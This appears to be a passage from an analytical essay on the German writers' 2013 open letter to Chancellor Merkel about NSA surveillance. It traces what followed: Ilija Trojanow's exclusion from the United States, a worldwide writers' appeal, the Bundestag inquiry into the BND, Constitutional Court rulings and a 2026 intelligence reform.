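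Basil explains better why people should care. She had met many Germans, including critical ones, who shrugged and said that everyone watches everyone. She answered that people who post their photographs online choose to let strangers see them, but don't thereby agree to let a foreign agency read everything else. She appealed to the German chancellor as a British citizen because, she wrote, Britain had lost its credibility when it detained David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, and supervised the destruction of the Guardian's hard drives. She hoped that if Germany took a firm stand, the rest of Europe would follow.

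Indifference was probably a bigger obstacle for the petition than published opposition. Outright attacks on the letter are hard to find in the German press of that summer. The government's defenders argued about the NSA and the BND but did not criticize the novelists. The clearest published example of this indifference, Josef Joffe's column about Merkel's telephone in the weekly Die Zeit, appeared only in late October and did not discuss the letter. In Watching America's translation, Joffe recalls that Helmut Schmidt, chancellor from 1974 to 1982, used to curse the Americans for listening to his conversations.

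Schmidt's reply is fair to anyone shocked that allies spy on each other's leaders, but it does not answer the letter. He was a head of government with valuable secrets, and Zeh and her co-signatories were complaining about the surveillance of people who had no such secrets.

### Why had the writers been so quiet?

Several commentators found the march interesting mainly because the marchers were writers. Bruck calls it the first public appearance by German authors in response to a controversial political topic, but this is true only of recent years. Basil recalls Group 47, the circle of post-war writers around Heinrich Böll and Günter Grass. Richter mentions that after the police shot the student Benno Ohnesorg in 1967, Grass and other authors demanded the resignation of West Berlin's mayor. But in 1989 the critic Hubert Winkels wrote in Der Spiegel that nobody any longer thought of using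 literature to intervene in how society organises itself.

Bruck attributes this to the parties having become too alike. In the 1970s and 1980s they fought over the Western alliance and relations with the East, and intellectuals took sides. In 2013 the parties agreed on the main questions, including the euro. When Die Zeit asked artists and thinkers which candidate they supported, 58.3 percent would not say. Mathias Greffrath, a journalist whom Bruck interviewed, attributed the silence to age. He said the rebels of 1968 had got tired and "would rather take part in supervised bicycle tours".

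The similarity between the parties may explain why writers stopped endorsing candidates, but not why they stopped protesting, since agreement among politicians gives outsiders more to object to. The film director Andres Veiel, who signed Zeh's letter, shows that a person can both support a party and protest. He told Die Zeit that he supported the Greens, and told Bruck that he saw himself as a troublemaker whose job was to show where democracy was being undermined.

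Zeh took up the question in *Treideln*, her 2013 poetics lecture, which Richter discusses at length. She blamed sensationalist journalism and growing individualism, and added a reason from her own experience. While she was writing *Angriff auf die Freiheit*, every unambiguous sentence sounded to her like an unacceptable generalisation. Writers work with nuance and find slogans embarrassing, but politics requires some. This seems to explain writers' behaviour better than the bicycle tours or the consensus on the euro do.

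### "No, you can't"

Richter raises the obvious objection that the boxes replace the letter's careful questions with a shout, "No, you can't", which people could find superficial or even kitschy. He defends the writers with an argument from *Treideln*, where Zeh holds that literature is meant to be art but that politics cannot do without kitsch, by which she means plain symbols with predictable effects. Political demands, unlike novels, cannot be ambiguous. But she adds that political writers should be as clear as the regulars' table in a pub without being as stupid, and should never be so crude that they damage their own cause.

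Zeh was writing about politics in general, and Richter applies the argument to the boxes. It explains the television coverage reasonably well. Berlin sees demonstrations almost daily, and national news programmes rarely cover one with twenty people in it, but the Tagesschau, the main evening news on German public television, covered this one. Richter explains this partly by who the demonstrators were and partly, following the philosopher Judith Butler, by the media's need for bodies on the street before they have an event to show. He goes too far when he suggests that the protest reached the national media only through the gathering at the Chancellery, because a national newspaper had printed the letter in July.

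He also attaches great importance to the fence. Drawing on the theorist Sara Ahmed's idea of "willfulness", he interprets the attempt to lift a box over it as reaching for something that those in power keep from the writers, and the policeman as the state defending its control of the space. He may be right, but the fence is there to protect the chancellor, and the laughter suggests that the writers themselves found the scene more comic than sinister.

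By Zeh's own standard, the slogan "No, you can't" is flawed because it blurs who should do what. It answers Obama, and Basil used it that way when she wrote that Germany needed to say it to America. But the writers delivered the boxes to Merkel, whom the letter had accused of doing too little. They demanded that she explain her strategy, but the signs Richter describes did not include that demand.

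## What became of the letter's questions, from October 2013 to 2026

Merkel apparently never replied. Over the next thirteen years, a Bundestag committee, the federal data protection commissioner and the Constitutional Court answered parts of the letter, though none did so at the writers' request. The writers meanwhile took their campaign abroad, partly because of an incident involving one of them at an airport.

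### How Trojanow was kept out of the United States

On 30 September 2013, twelve days after the march, American Airlines refused to let Ilija Trojanow board a flight from Salvador da Bahia in Brazil to Miami. He was on his way to a German studies conference in Denver. In *The net is tightening*, Trojanow writes that the clerk typed in his name, paused and fetched her superior, who said that the airline had to notify the American authorities. Forty-five minutes before departure, the clerk told him, without giving a reason, that he could not enter the United States and should apply for a visa.

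Accounts differ about his travel papers. Words Without Borders (2014) reports that the Americans denied him a visa, while Cote writes that they turned him away at the border. PEN America's *PEN Protests Exclusion of Bulgarian-German Writer from U.S* states that he already held a visa for the trip. In his own account, which is the most detailed and probably the right one, he had an approved ESTA, the electronic permit that lets Germans make short visits without a visa, and he never reached the border. The confusion most likely comes from an earlier episode, which he dates to 2012, when the American consulate in Munich refused him a visa for a guest professorship and issued it only after the university protested.

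Many people assumed that Washington was punishing Trojanow for criticizing the NSA. Common Dreams' *The Banning of NSA Critic and Author Ilija Trojanow* calls this explanation "obvious", but the American authorities never gave a reason, and his trouble with the consulate began before the letter and before Snowden. His 2009 book with Zeh could explain both refusals, but so could something unrelated to surveillance. German diplomats took up the case, the Associated Press (2013) reported, and according to IFEX he entered the US on a visa on 8 November to speak in New York about surveillance. In an interview carried by PEN America's *German NSA Critic Denied Entry Into United States*, Trojanow said his case did not deserve so much attention, which he attributed to people's frustration that they could do nothing about the NSA.

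### Writers Against Mass Surveillance

The refusal prompted Isabel Fargo Cole, an American translator living in Berlin, to join Zeh, Trojanow, Eva Menasse, Priya Basil, the Danish writer Janne Teller and Josef Haslinger, the president of the German PEN Center. Cole writes in Words Without Borders that she was embarrassed to see her country "reduced to Soviet-style tactics". The seven soon decided to look beyond Trojanow's case and write a more universal version of the July letter. They gathered signatures discreetly by e-mail and did not all meet until the launch.

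On 10 December 2013, newspapers in some 30 countries printed the appeal, signed by 562 writers from 83 countries. Five of them were Nobel laureates, including Günter Grass and J.M. Coetzee, and a sixth, Nadine Gordimer, signed soon afterwards. American newspapers treated the text as political advertising and asked for payment, which the group could not afford. Within a month, more than 195,000 people had signed the appeal on Change.org, nearly three times as many as had signed the open letter by September.

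In July the writers had put questions to one head of government, but their new appeal asked none and named no state or programme. Cole says this was deliberate, partly to keep others from misusing the text politically and partly because surveillance does not stop at borders. The writers now accused companies as well as states. The English text, in PEN America's *A Stand for Democracy in the Digital Age*, contains concrete demands, which the July letter lacked. It demands that people be able to determine how far anyone may collect and use their data, find out where the data are, and have illegally collected data deleted. It also calls on the United Nations to create an International Bill of Digital Rights and on governments to sign it.

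The German version gives citizens a right to *mitentscheiden*, to have a say in the decision, while the English version has them make the decision themselves. The German is more realistic, since no state could run a tax office if each taxpayer decided what data it may store.

The writers also kept the presumption of innocence from the July letter and added a worse argument, that surveillance is theft because the data "belongs to us". People can sell what they own, so this argument would excuse any company whose customers have clicked "agree". The Constitutional Court had avoided this problem in 1983 by holding that nobody has absolute control over data about them.

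Eight days after the appeal, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy in the digital age. Germany and Brazil had introduced the draft in November, before the writers published their appeal. The resolution was not binding, so it fell short of the convention the writers had called for and of the additional protocol that Merkel had announced in July.

The appeal had a more direct effect in the Bundestag. On 16 December the Greens asked parliament to support its aims, and Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2013), in *Die Demokratie verteidigen im digitalen Zeitalter*, reprinted it in full. They wanted the government to:

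- instruct the federal prosecutor to pursue any crimes by foreign services;
- have the European Commission consider infringement proceedings against Britain;
- bring a case against the United States before the UN Human Rights Committee;
- press for the suspension of the transatlantic trade talks and of the agreements on passenger and bank data.

These are roughly the measures that Zeh and her co-signatories had left out of their July letter. The Greens had already proposed them on 18 November, three weeks before the writers' appeal, so the appeal was an occasion to propose them again rather than their source. With 63 of 631 seats, the Greens also had no hope of passing the motion against Merkel's new coalition with the Social Democrats, which took office the next day.

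Zeh wrote to Merkel again on 15 May 2014. Her second open letter compares digitalisation to the Industrial Revolution, which broadens the subject far beyond the NSA. The comparison supports the case for regulation, because factories ran for decades before parliaments limited working hours, and few people now regret those limits. It also made the letter easier to leave unanswered, because the government could have dealt with a question about XKeyscore in a page but could hardly have covered such a broad subject as briefly.

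In late 2016 Zeh was one of more than twenty initiators of a draft Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The draft was written collectively, and outsiders cannot tell which parts are hers. The draft, which the EU has not adopted, rules out suspicionless mass surveillance and has articles on algorithms and artificial intelligence, including a right to have a human review harmful automated decisions.

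### The chancellor's telephone and the "no-spy" agreement

The writers had demanded the full truth about the spying. The next major disclosure came on 23 October 2013, when the German government said it had information that American intelligence might be monitoring Merkel's mobile phone. She called Obama the same day. The White House said the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but it did not say whether it had done so in the past. The next day, Merkel said that spying among friends "is simply not on".

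She had not spoken that way about the surveillance of everyone else. The federal prosecutor made the same distinction in June 2014, when he opened an investigation into the tapping of her phone but not into the mass collection of Germans' data, for which he saw too little evidence. A year later he closed the case because he could not prove the tapping in court.

In December 2013 Merkel was still pressing for the "no-spy" agreement that Pofalla had presented in August as a reason to trust the Americans. By January 2014 German newspapers were reporting that the talks had all but failed, and no agreement followed. In May 2015 German media published e-mails between the Chancellery and the White House which showed that the American side had avoided promising an agreement even before the 2013 election. Pofalla may have mistaken politeness for an offer, but even if he did, the government had very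 little in writing to support what it told voters about the prospect of an agreement.

Germany took its harshest step against the United States in July 2014, when it asked the CIA's representative in Berlin to leave. It did so because police had arrested a BND employee who had sold 218 secret documents to American agents for €25,000, not because of NSA surveillance.

### What the Bundestag inquiry found

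On 20 March 2014 the Bundestag set up an eight-member committee of inquiry. Its chairman, Clemens Binninger, resigned after six days because the other members insisted on inviting Snowden, whose documents the committee was investigating. The committee did invite Snowden, but he never testified. He refused the coalition's proposal to question him by video link from Moscow, and the opposition failed in court to have him brought to Berlin.

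It did learn a good deal about the BND. In an operation called Eikonal, the BND and the NSA had jointly tapped cables at a Deutsche Telekom site in Frankfurt. The BND obtained an order under the G10 Act, which covers communications with one end in Germany, and used it to reach the purely foreign traffic on the same cables, which it believed required no order. Witnesses also conceded that the filter for removing Germans' messages had not worked perfectly, as the opposition had suspected in 2013.

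The larger finding concerned selectors, the search terms an intelligence service uses to pick messages out of a data stream. The NSA gave the BND at least hundreds of thousands of telephone numbers, e-mail addresses and IP addresses. The BND loaded them into its own systems and passed on the results. Its staff had noticed in 2005 that some of the terms targeted European companies and authorities. They eventually removed about 40,000, some only after using them.

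The government would not show the committee the list and instead appointed Kurt Graulich, a former administrative judge, to read it. He reported that the NSA had targeted many German companies and, to a significant extent, European government agencies, and that it had broken its agreement with Germany. In October 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal to share the list with the committee.

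In the letter, Zeh and her co-signatories suspected that German services used the NSA to get round German law. They were right to suspect a partnership but wrong about who was using whom. The selectors show the NSA using a German service to spy on Germany's neighbours and, in part, on Germany. The letter also asked whether the surveillance was politically wanted. Nothing in the inquiry proves that Merkel wanted it, and the record looks more like neglect. In April 2015 the Chancellery admitted technical and organisational failings at the BND. That fits the letter's phrase about a government accepting the harm better than its question about intent.

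The BND had also been spying on friendly states with search terms of its own. Until late 2013 these covered some 3,300 targets, about two thirds of them connected with EU and NATO states. Merkel, the inquiry's last witness, testified on 16 February 2017 that she had not known this when she condemned spying among friends. Her defence is credible but awkward, because her own office supervised the BND. The committee reported that June, but the government parties and the opposition disagreed about what the evidence showed, and the opposition wrote a dissent.

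### The legal basis for the BND's surveillance

The writers' most concrete question was how the German services could justify using XKeyscore without a legal basis. Andrea Voßhoff, the federal data protection commissioner, came closest to answering it after inspecting the BND's listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. In a confidential report that leaked in 2016, she listed XKeyscore among seven databases that the BND had been running without the formal orders the law required. She also objected that the software collected data on many people who were not suspected of anything. The writers had therefore been largely right about the BND, although they could not have known it in July 2013.

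The Bundestag responded to the inquiry's findings by passing the BND law of October 2016. Until then the BND had intercepted communications between foreigners abroad largely without a statutory basis, on the theory that Article 10 did not protect them. The new law expressly allowed this interception, including from cables in Germany, and created a small panel to approve it. It restricted spying on EU citizens and institutions, but critics complained, with some justification, that it mostly legalized existing practice.

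Reporters Without Borders, the civil rights group GFF and several journalists challenged the law. According to PBS's *German court nixes law allowing foreign telecom monitoring*, they argued that the BND's surveillance could also affect German reporters who work with colleagues abroad. On 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled in their favour, holding that the BND must respect basic rights even when it monitors foreigners in other countries, and that the law violated Article 10 and the freedom of the press. Statewatch's *German constitutional court federal intelligence service telecoms surveillance powers are unconstitutional* quotes the court as also applying this to data transfers and cooperation with foreign services.

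The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) states in its headnotes that strategic surveillance of foreign telecommunications is in principle compatible with Article 10. Zeh and her co-signatories had treated collection without suspicion as an attack on the rule of law in itself, but the court allowed it and asked for limits, purposes and independent control. The ruling mainly helped foreigners, although the letter was about German citizens. The court could not give Germans, who are foreigners to the NSA, the same protection from that agency.

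EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, traces the case behind the ruling back to Snowden's disclosures. The documents led to the inquiry, the inquiry to the 2016 law, and the law to the complaint. The letter was not one of those steps. It may have helped to keep attention on the subject in 2013, but nobody has shown that any of these events, including the ruling, would have gone differently without it.

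In March 2021, the Bundestag passed a new BND law that created the Independent Control Council, in which former federal judges and prosecutors check many of the BND's surveillance orders before they take effect. In its *Entschließungsantrag zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021), the FDP-Fraktion welcomed the prior check but objected that it covered only communications between foreign countries. The old G10 procedure still applied when one end was in Germany, so people in Germany, on whose behalf the writers had complained, did not get the new safeguard.

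The Federal Constitutional Court addressed that gap three years later, in its *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024). The case dated from 2016 and concerned the BND's power to screen traffic between Germany and other countries for cyberattacks. The court found that this power had an "exceptional reach" and intruded far more severely than the surveillance it had reviewed in 1999, because people now do so much more electronically. It declared the power partly unconstitutional. Among other things, it faulted the rules on removing purely domestic messages and the oversight by the part-time G10 Commission. The court left the provision in force but gave the Bundestag until 31 December 2026 to fix it.

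### The reform of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Bundestag used the deadline to pass a much broader reform, by 308 votes to 190 with 71 abstentions. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt called it the reform of the century. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it, the far-right AfD and the Left voted against it, and the Greens abstained (Rath 2026, *BND und Verfassungsschutz*). After a Bundestag vote, a law still has to go to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and needs the president's signature.

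Under the reform, the BND may take active measures as well as gather intelligence. For example, it may shut down the servers of state hackers who attack Germany. The Verfassungsschutz may secretly enter homes under strict conditions, extract data from devices, and use AI-supported data analysis and biometric image searches on the internet. Oversight moves to the Independent Control Council, which partly addresses the FDP's 2021 objection.

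In 2013 the writers had asked whether German services profited from American information and whether that explained Merkel's hesitation. The government now says openly that the services do profit. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports that Germany prevented a number of planned terrorist attacks only because foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tip. The government wants to end this dependence, but the main reason for its intelligence reform is the growing activity of foreign intelligence services, above all those of Russia, China and Iran. Nina Warken, who oversees the BND in the Chancellery and was once a deputy member of the NSA inquiry, told the Bundestag in September that Germany had too often left its security to its partners (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026). She wants to strengthen the services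 because of the same dependence that the writers had treated as a reason to suspect them. After several years of Russian attacks, many Germans probably find her argument persuasive.

Konstantin von Notz of the Greens, a full member of the same inquiry, supports the BND part of the reform and its new oversight, but not the powers for the Verfassungsschutz. The Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) records that the Left's Clara Bünger warned of blanket mass surveillance by AI. The law's supporters say it allows less than that, but von Notz also complained that the biometric searches have no meaningful threshold.

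GFF's *Stellungnahme Entwurf Reform Nachrichtendienstrecht* raises a more fundamental objection. Courts have let intelligence services monitor people on weaker grounds than the police need because the services only gather information. GFF argues that a service that also takes action loses its claim to those lower standards. The 2020 judgment gives this argument some support, because the court allowed the Bundestag to make the BND responsible for the early detection of dangers from abroad only on condition that no operational powers followed from it. The government may find another constitutional basis for the new powers, but both von Notz and Bünger expect trouble at the court.

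GFF also objects to the BND's new power to conduct surveillance inside Germany when it follows a target across the border. Three days before the vote, Leisegang and Biselli (2026) reported in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* that the coalition's late amendments still let the BND enter private homes in Germany and monitor journalists.

None of this binds the NSA. In April 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the statute behind PRISM, for two years. Even if the statute expires, the NSA may keep collecting data until the surveillance court's current certifications run out.
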